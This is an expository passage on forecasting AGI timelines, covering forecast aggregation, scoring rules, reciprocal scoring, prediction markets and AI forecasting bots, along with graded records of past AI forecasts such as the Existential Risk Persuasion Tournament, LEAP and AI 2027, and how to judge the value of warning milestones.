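| Geometric mean of odds | 15.1% | 10.1% |

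To get the geometric mean of odds, the organiser converts each probability into odds (20% is 1 to 4, or 0.25), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability. If the lowest forecast drops from 1% to 0.1%, this result falls considerably, while the arithmetic mean barely changes and the median stays the same.

The best way to combine forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. If they have the same information but make random errors when converting it into numbers, Tetlock and colleagues expect simple averaging to be enough. If each forecaster knows something the others don't, the average is too moderate, because it dilutes each person's evidence instead of adding it up. The geometric mean of odds gives a confident sceptic more weight than a simple average does, which improves the combined forecast if the sceptic has strong evidence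 but not if they answered carelessly, in which case it makes the forecast worse.

Combining forecasts of dates takes more care than combining probabilities. If five people's median forecasts are 2029, 2031, 2035, 2050 and 3000, the mean is 2229, a year none of them would defend, while the median is 2035. Metaculus takes the median for yes-or-no questions but averages whole distributions for numerical ones, so the combined forecast is suitably wide when forecasters disagree.

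Combining forecasts usually improves accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that taking the median of tournament participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual performance.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. To be useful, they must also tell likely events from unlikely ones. If a quarter of the events in a tournament happen, someone who answers 25% to every question is perfectly calibrated but doesn't do this.

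The Brier score measures both skills together. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens (0.1 squared) and 0.81 if it doesn't (0.9 squared). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. The table shows this for someone who thinks an event is 70% likely. It also shows a simpler rule that uses the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome instead of the squared difference.

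| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Expected plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The honest answer has the lowest expected penalty under the Brier score, but if the penalty were the plain difference between forecast and outcome, the same person would do best by claiming to be certain. In general, someone who believes the probability is *p* and reports *f* has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when the report matches the belief.

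Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes extreme overconfidence much more than the Brier score does. If one person gives a 1% chance that AGI will arrive by a certain date, another gives 0.1%, and it does arrive by then, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.980 and 0.998), but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who gave 0% would get an infinite penalty.

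Prizes can undo the incentive for honest forecasting that a proper scoring rule creates. If only the top few places in a large contest bring money or prestige, an honest forecaster will often lose to someone who exaggerated and got lucky. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) suggests keeping the winners anonymous, so that forecasters have less reason to gamble for a top place.

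### When the event is years away

A score for a forecast about 2045 comes too late to motivate the forecaster or help them correct their mistakes. Making hundreds of ten-year forecasts at once doesn't solve this because, as the research organisation Rethink Priorities points out, nobody could learn directly from them for a decade, and a single shock such as a pandemic could spoil many of them together. Old forecasts offer limited help. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that many are too vague to grade or depend on data that nobody reliably collects any more.

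Another problem with AGI forecasts is that AGI's failure to arrive is only weak evidence about who was right. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance that AGI will arrive within three years, another gives 5%, and three years pass without it. The first forecaster gave that outcome a 50% chance and the second gave it 95%, so the likelihood ratio (how much more probable the outcome was under one forecast than the other) is 0.95 ÷ 0.50, or 1.9 to 1 in favour of the second. Someone who initially trusted the two equally should now be about 66% confident that the second forecaster is the better guide.

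The difference looks much bigger in the Brier scores, which are 0.25 for the first forecaster and 0.0025 for the second. But a single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, and the first forecaster had given this outcome a 50% chance all along.

If both forecasters renewed the same forecasts every three years and AGI still didn't arrive, the ratio would reach 6.9 to 1 after nine years and pass 20 to 1 only after fifteen. People who expect AGI soon can therefore be wrong for a long time before the evidence against them becomes strong. Strong evidence against a confident sceptic can come suddenly. If AGI arrived within the first three years, the evidence would immediately favour the first forecaster by 10 to 1.

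### Paying people to predict other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait for an outcome by scoring forecasts against other people's forecasts. The organiser splits skilled forecasters into two groups and pays each person according to how close they come to the other group's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues argue in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) that if the other group is trying to find the truth, the best way to predict its median is to do the same.

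Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other can do so without doing any work. In one of Karger and colleagues' examples, three people forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize if they all give the same number. They would win if they all said zero, all repeated a figure from a quick web search, or all built a serious model and agreed on its result. Serious work becomes the only winning strategy if everyone knows that at least one person always does it and believes that it leads to the same answer.

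That second condition is doubtful for AGI, since well-informed people who study the same evidence make forecasts that are decades apart. Forecasters may also hold back private information. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams, because if each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, there is a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But an employee who has seen an AI company's unreleased model knows something that outsiders may have no chance of finding, and reciprocal scoring would give that employee a reason to ignore it. Forecasters might also put in little effort or collude with a friend in the other group.

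A shared bias is harder to fix, because reciprocal scoring rewards people for reproducing whatever error they expect the other group to make. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little bias to exploit, but those records come mostly from short-range questions.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 members of the public in June 2021, using questions about COVID-19, the weather and markets that resolved within a month. They told one group that prizes would depend on Brier scores, and another that prizes would depend on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group's prizes did not depend on accuracy. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the control group. The reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the Brier group on a second measure, which added up the squared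 distance from the outcome of each of the five quantiles people gave. This measure favours people who bunch their quantiles together, so it is a poor test of whether their ranges were honest.

The experiment also made the task easier than it would be in practice. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that participants were predicting people more skilled than themselves, which gave them a stronger incentive to be truthful than predicting their peers would have. A test on one-month questions also could not show that the method works over decades. In a later paper, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that the gains may extend only one to five years ahead, though they think even that would be very valuable.

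### Does short-range skill carry over?

Another approach is to score people on questions that resolve soon, then rely on the AGI forecasts of those who score best. This assumes that forecasting skill lasts and that it applies to long-range questions. The first assumption has good support. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, describe growing evidence that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate, and studied two seasons of a geopolitical tournament to find ways to identify them.

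Evidence for the second assumption is thin. Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast the spread of nuclear weapons better than other participants did, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092. As forecasts reached further ahead, errors also grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons. So expertise can still help 25 years out, at least on some subjects.

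Only a few dozen people took part, however, and only three countries on the nuclear list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers. The researchers chose slow-changing subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. The study compared specialists with non-specialists, so it does not show whether an individual's record on one-year questions predicts their record on 25-year ones.

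The Forecasting Research Institute compared individuals' short-range accuracy with their beliefs about threats to humanity by 2100 and found that the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate short-range forecasters therefore don't share a view that other people could adopt. Short-range skill may still be useful at long range, because nobody knows yet which of the long-range beliefs are right.

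Rethink Priorities compared forecasts over different ranges using 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record forecasts. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.162 for forecasts less than a year ahead and 0.140 for those more than five years ahead, of which there were only 1,369. A longer range is unlikely to make events easier to predict, so the long-range questions were probably easier for other reasons.

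In the same data, events happened less often than people predicted, and this bias was larger for more distant events. But forecasters have made the opposite mistake about AI, and superforecasters in particular underestimated its progress on several benchmarks, so the bias is not a good reason to lower every forecast of AGI.

### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's forecast. Traders with more accurate forecasts can profit by moving the price toward them, without waiting for anyone to score their forecasts. This works well enough on questions that resolve soon that researchers use market prices as a benchmark for other forecasts.

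Questions that take years to resolve tie up traders' money. For example, a contract might pay $1 in ten years if AGI has arrived by then. A trader who thinks this is 50% likely expects to receive 50 cents. If safe bonds pay 5% a year, 31 cents in bonds would grow to 50 cents over the same ten years, so the trader should pay no more than 31 cents for the contract. The same limit applies to the opposite contract, which pays $1 if AGI has not arrived. If the two contracts together cost $1, the price of the "yes" contract can be anywhere from 31 to 69 cents without giving this trader a reason to buy either one. For a one-month question, the range would be only 49.8 to 50.2 cents.

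An exchange could narrow the range by paying interest on the money it holds. But someone who expects AGI to make everyone rich, or to kill everyone, has little reason to want a payout after it arrives.

Sarma and colleagues add that people with a stake in AI companies may want to move the price to influence what others believe. Moving the price costs least when few people are trading, which is common on distant questions. Informed traders could profit by pushing the price back, but they would have to lock up their money for years.

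### AI systems as forecasters

In 2026, AI systems came close to the best human forecasters on short-range questions. Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments pit ten of its professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won the summer round by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

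The points come from the logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities. A lead of 0.26 points is like assigning a 50% probability to the outcome that occurred when the other team assigned 49.9%. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points, equivalent to 50% against 41%.

A result this close doesn't prove that the teams are equal. In the spring round, the professionals led by 1.25 points on 99 shared questions. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*, the 95% confidence interval ran from a 4.9-point lead for the professionals to a 2.4-point lead for the bots. Individual professionals also did better than the team result suggests. When Wilson ranked people and bots together for the summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten.

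ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasting test, gave a similar result in July. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time.

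Critics also questioned whether the AI systems were doing their own forecasting. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets and other forecasting platforms, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that top systems may just be repackaging market prices. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters. But *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it.

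Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, asked agents built on eight recent models to answer 287 questions as if it were 1 July 2026. The agents could search news archives and the web, but the researchers screened out later information and blocked known prediction-market sites to keep market prices from them. On the 54 questions linked to Polymarket, a large prediction market, the leading agents matched the market's accuracy, and the best three did slightly better. Copying market prices is therefore unlikely to explain all of AI's success at forecasting.

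Wang and colleagues also found that the agents did worse on average than a constant 50% forecast on about a quarter of the questions. This doesn't necessarily mean they forecast badly, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always answered either 75% or 25% would also do worse than the constant forecast a quarter of the time. Squared error is a better measure of the agents' limits, and even the best agent's was only about 31% lower than the constant forecast's.

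*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that many leading models make highly correlated predictions. Combining their forecasts of AGI therefore helps less than combining forecasts from people who think independently. Adding weaker forecasters can make the combined forecast worse. In the summer FutureEval round, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, far more than the top ten did.

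The biggest practical advantage of AI forecasters is speed. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, was sceptical of them in 2025. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says he now thinks they are close to human performance, and that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. A government could therefore ask for forecasts under dozens of policies, which would be slow and expensive with a human panel.

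None of these results shows that AI can forecast events many years away. The spring FutureEval questions, for example, all came due within about five months. Wang and colleagues' method gives quick results by asking about past events, but it works only for events after a model's training data ends, since otherwise the data might contain the answer. To test an AI's ten-year forecasts this way, researchers would need a capable model whose training data contained nothing about the last ten years.

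## How earlier AI forecasts turned out

Researchers have graded many older and shorter-range forecasts about AI, though nobody can yet grade today's forecasts of AGI for the 2030s. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, some of them decades old. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and the predictions that had already failed were much like those still open. Many of the early predictions were decades too soon.

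The experts Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* expected a longer wait. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI able to do most jobs as well as a typical person would arrive by about 2040–2050, and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2075. It will be a long time before anyone can judge how accurate these forecasts were.

More recent forecasting records cover nearer events, such as AI companies' revenue and AI models' scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Most forecasters have erred in the other direction on these, expecting too little.

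### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes.

Across those 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could explain. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen,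 or about quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on such questions.

The two groups' forecasts differed widely on AI, which changed quickly. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three language benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
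| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI performs at gold-medal level at the Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, but there the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. The superforecasters seem to have expected less from new technology in general, which made them more accurate than the experts on climate and less accurate on AI. The groups' equal overall scores therefore depend on the mix of subjects, and more AI questions would have favoured the experts.

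Each row of the table gives some reason to trust the experts on AI more, with a likelihood ratio of between 2 and 4 to 1 in their favour. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that would be correct only if the four outcomes were independent, and they weren't, because better language models raised all the scores together. The true combined ratio is probably much closer to the ratio for a single question.

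Participants in the tournament also forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. Because both groups thought this was unlikely, the outcome will be weak evidence of which group forecast better unless he does affirm it.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the standing panel whose experts forecast AGI in 2050. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has 60 superforecasters and more than 330 experts, including computer scientists, AI industry professionals, economists and policy specialists. Members of the public also take part. Panelists answer new questions every month and give their reasons, so researchers can later see who was wrong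 and why.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025 and later compared its forecasts with what happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, and experts somewhat less. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
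|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most panelists lower | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd 23%, panel average well below that | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
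| Share of work that AI assists, end of 2025 | Most panelists 4% | 5.7% |

The largest errors were on the two benchmarks. FrontierMath contains hundreds of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. Todd had expected AI to score 97% in 2030, and it came within three points of that more than three years early. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, AI scored more than twice Todd's forecast a year early, even though his forecast had been well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public.

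The time-horizon forecasts seem more accurate on close inspection. Time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that AI completes at a given success rate. Todd writes that AI had already reached the panel's forecast in April, but the research organisation METR published the measurement on 8 May. At 3 hours 6 minutes, it exceeded the public's median forecast but was slightly below the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters. Both groups had expected the rise from 1.5 hours to about 3.5 to take more than eight months, but most of it came within three weeks of the start of the survey. In October, Todd thought his own forecast of six hours by the end of the year was on track.

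Revenue in the table is annualised: it is what the companies would earn in a year at their current rate. Revenue forecasts could also be too optimistic. Todd predicted $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 but thinks that may turn out too high. The forecast for AI-assisted work was too low by less than two percentage points, but actual use was still more than 40% higher than expected. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the panel's 2025 white paper, gives a median expert forecast that 18% of US work hours will be AI-assisted in 2030, roughly four times the level when the panel answered.

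Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether this would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misinterpreted benchmark scores. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just doubled a tiny score may be close to a big jump.

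In 2025 and again nine months later, 264 panelists estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In spring 2026, the superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. A group that was too cautious about AI in 2022 won't necessarily stay that way, so it would be a mistake to move everyone's forecast dates earlier by the size of their old errors.

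Some of LEAP's questions will be harder to grade than questions about benchmark scores. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. One reader objected that the post had probably misreported the answers to this question. People may also disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true.

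### The forecast about unsolved mathematics

AI researchers' largest known forecasting error was about mathematics. Todd reports that the December 2024 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI had more than 1,000 respondents, and their median date for AI solving a long-standing problem in mathematics was about 2054. The question gave as an example the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.

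On 8 September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI published a solution to one of them. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an internal AI system's proof that the equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity, a point at which the smooth solution breaks down. OpenAI also released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the result and a controversy surrounding it.

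More results followed within weeks. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. According to djbinder (2026) in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, on 20 November. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof is more than 250,000 pages long.

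The size of the survey's error depends on how much probability the researchers put on the first two years, since a median of 2054 doesn't rule out 2026. Someone whose median was 29 years away, and who expected the same chance every year, would have given the event about a 4% chance of happening within 21 months. Todd gave it 7% by the end of 2027. Other forecasters were closer. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. Sarma and colleagues note, however, that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or lower and another quarter at 81% or higher.

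Many of LEAP's more confident panelists cited a January 2025 remark by the head of Google DeepMind, who said his company was close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. A different company solved it 20 months later. Panelists who dismissed the remark as corporate publicity were ignoring one of the better pieces of evidence they had.

In June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, but only 17 people had answered. To count, an AI must work independently and its proof must be published in a peer-reviewed journal, so the question could stay open for years after a computer has checked the proof.

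Todd had expected AI to have much more trouble with unsolved problems than with hard problems whose answers someone already knew, and there is a gap. In autumn 2026, when the best score on FrontierMath was above 90%, AI had solved only 10 of the benchmark's 49 separate open problems, five of them with human help, as *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports. OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of roughly 9%. But a system with a low success rate can solve hundreds of open problems if a company runs it on thousands. Todd and many others focused on AI's success rate and paid too little attention to the number of attempts it could make.

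### Forecasters who expected fast progress

Not everyone underestimated progress on the benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast that year's AI progress, and 421 people answered. This is the group whose median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

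| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
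| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

On FrontierMath, these readers were almost exactly right about the end of 2025, while most LEAP panelists predicted a lower score for a date a year later. Part of the readers' success came from timing. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, after the survey had opened, and its score of 24% was already above the median that earlier respondents had given for the end of 2025, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*. Later respondents knew this and gave much higher answers. Even on a one-year question, checking the latest results before answering was a big advantage.

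The readers were least accurate about developments outside the laboratory. They underestimated revenue by almost half and expected the public to be about three times as concerned about AI as it was. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating from "medium" to "high" for its models' potential to help people make biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from on these questions than on benchmarks.

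Epoch AI also found that respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. Their accuracy on 2025 therefore gives little reason to prefer one group's AGI dates over the other's. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about AGI. For example, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades while thinking that benchmarks measure only part of what matters.

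### How the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, contained many numerical predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared actual AI progress with each one in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that, overall, AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace. An update with data up to July raised the estimate to about 75%.

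The individual results varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, but this took six months rather than the two months in the scenario. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. AI Digest's readers also overestimated progress on this benchmark.

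The 65% comes from averaging over categories of prediction. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over individual predictions, they got a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Suppose, for example, that three predictions about computing power each have a pace of 1, while one about benchmarks and one about revenue each have a pace of 0.4. The average of the five predictions is 0.76, but the average of the three categories is 0.6, because the three computing predictions count only once. Lifland and Kokotajlo consider the category figure the better guide, which is reasonable if predictions in the same category tend to succeed or fail together.

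In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. The table shows when these events would happen if the scenario's entire timeline after April 2025 were stretched to match each pace.

| Pace | Programming fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

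The choice of average therefore moves the forecast date of superintelligence by about a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, and with that adjustment the 65% pace gave mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Grading your own forecast involves many such choices. For example, METR's measurements of time horizon rose at 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, which contained an error, and at 1.04 times the pace of a curve that the group's model should have produced. An outside grader would probably have used the published curve. The group also marked AI's help with research as behind schedule, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. However, it published its spreadsheet and chose the average that made *AI 2027* look worse.

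By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70–90%. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had sped up overall AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. The team had spent years on the subject, and many people considered it too bullish, but it was still surprised by how quickly AI sped up its own development.

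### Company leaders and loud predictions

Todd thinks the leaders of AI companies were the main group that expected too much, and only by a little. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that over the last 18 months, whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a much harsher impression. This website grades "the loudest public predictions about AI". It had settled five by September 2026, and only the prediction of a gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The four misses were Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

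These verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Five predictions are too few to judge anyone's record, and collecting attention-getting predictions selects for the boldest ones. The ledger also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, just like one that never comes true. Counting missed deadlines penalises only forecasts that put events too early. The 2054 median for mathematics was 28 years too late, but it could never appear as a miss on such a list because nobody said that AI wouldn't solve a famous problem before then.

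The size of the error matters more to someone who has to plan. A manager who prepares for an event six months away wastes some effort if it takes eighteen, but a university that didn't expect AI to solve famous open problems until the 2050s had no plan for when it did so in 2026.

### How far to trust the pattern

The evidence supports raising short-range forecasts of AI's technical abilities when they come from generalists or from AI researchers as a whole. But several features of the record make the underestimates look larger and more consistent than they were.

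One is the timing of the count. In October 2026, a forecast of a benchmark score for December could already be proven too low, because AI had passed it, but it couldn't yet be proven too high. Anyone who grades forecasts before their deadlines will therefore find more underestimates than overestimates, even among unbiased forecasters. Todd's revenue forecast, for example, could still turn out to be too high. The timing can't explain FrontierMath, where AI passed the forecast by 62 percentage points, but it could explain some of the closer cases.

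The choice of questions can also skew the record of past forecasts. Forecasters like benchmarks because they produce clear numbers, and AI companies work hard to raise the scores that people watch. Abilities that are hard to measure, such as running a project well for months, rarely appear in the record. If AI improves more slowly at those abilities, a record made up mostly of benchmarks will exaggerate how much people underestimate AI progress overall.

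The errors are also correlated. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in its survey tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect the same general ability. A forecaster who missed the faster trend after 2024 would have underestimated nearly all of them. A dozen underestimates from 2025 and 2026 may therefore come from only one or two surprises, and the forecasts could have been too high if the trend had slowed instead.

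Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. Sceptics deserve a little credit for this, but it doesn't show that they understand AI better, because many people who forecast early dates for AGI expected the same. Todd, for example, thought there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would "continue pretty much as normal for a while".

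### Politics is harder to extrapolate

In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Cleo Nardo (2026) doubts that the people who have forecast AI's abilities well will do as well from now on. Nardo looks back at *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, models that reason by writing notes to themselves, wide use of AI assistants by 2026, and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. But he was mostly wrong to expect a large surge of AI propaganda, an internet split into separate ideological versions, and AI that changed people's political opinions.

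*AI 2027* has a similar record so far. Its technical predictions are roughly on track. It also predicted that China would bring its AI companies and their computing power under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with each other.

Nardo's explanation is that people forecast AI's abilities mainly by extending steady trends, even when the predictions sounded like science fiction. No such trend exists for whether the United States and China will negotiate, or how the public will react to a serious AI accident. As AI becomes more important, its future depends more on such questions, so Nardo expects forecasts to get worse even if forecasters' technical skill stays the same.

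Two scenarios with overlapping authors are a small sample, and their political predictions were often dramatic and required several unlikely events. Superforecasters, who earned their reputation in geopolitics, may also do better on such questions than AI specialists do. But the tournament suggests that their skill does not fully extend to AI progress, to which they gave lower probabilities than the specialists did. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Its success in predicting revenue or coding ability gives little reason to trust it, or anyone else with a similar record, on whether that assumption will hold.

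## What makes a milestone informative

Since nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI, planners also watch for milestones that should come before it. They could track almost anything, from a benchmark score to a fall in hiring, but would learn little from most of it. A milestone is worth tracking if it passes five tests:

1. It is more likely to happen if AGI is near than if AGI is far off.
2. It happens early enough for someone to act on it. The interval between a milestone and the event it warns of is called the lead time.
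3. Outsiders can settle from public evidence whether it has happened.
4. AI companies can't easily reach it without building the ability it is meant to indicate.
5. Someone can name a decision that it would change.

These requirements often conflict. Much of the best evidence about how AI is changing AI research is inside companies, where outsiders can't check it. A public benchmark is easy to check but also easy to train for.

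### What a signal is worth

The funder in the earlier example can pay for a slow programme or a quick one. The slow programme is worth 10 units if AGI is more than four years away and nothing otherwise, while the quick one is worth 4 in either case. At even odds, the funder chooses the slow programme because its expected value is 5.

Now suppose the funder can watch for a signal before choosing. The signal has an 80% chance of appearing if AGI is near and a 30% chance if AGI is far off.

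| | Signal appears | No signal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this happening | 55% | 45% |
| Chance that AGI is far off | 27% | 78% |
| Expected value of the slow programme | 2.7 | 7.8 |
| Expected value of the quick programme | 4 | 4 |
| Better choice | Quick | Slow |

The funder gets 4 in the first case and 7.8 in the second, for a probability-weighted average of 5.7. Perfect foresight would give 7, so the signal provides 0.7 of the 2 units the funder could gain from information.

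The signal's appearance favours near AGI by 2.7 to 1 (0.8 ÷ 0.3), while its absence favours far-off AGI by 3.5 to 1 (0.7 ÷ 0.2), so the funder learns slightly more if the signal doesn't appear.

A weaker signal can be worth nothing. If the signal had a 60% chance of appearing when AGI was far off, instead of 30%, the funder who saw it would still put the chance that AGI is far off at 43%. The slow programme is the better choice when that chance is above 40%, so the funder would choose it whether or not the signal appeared.

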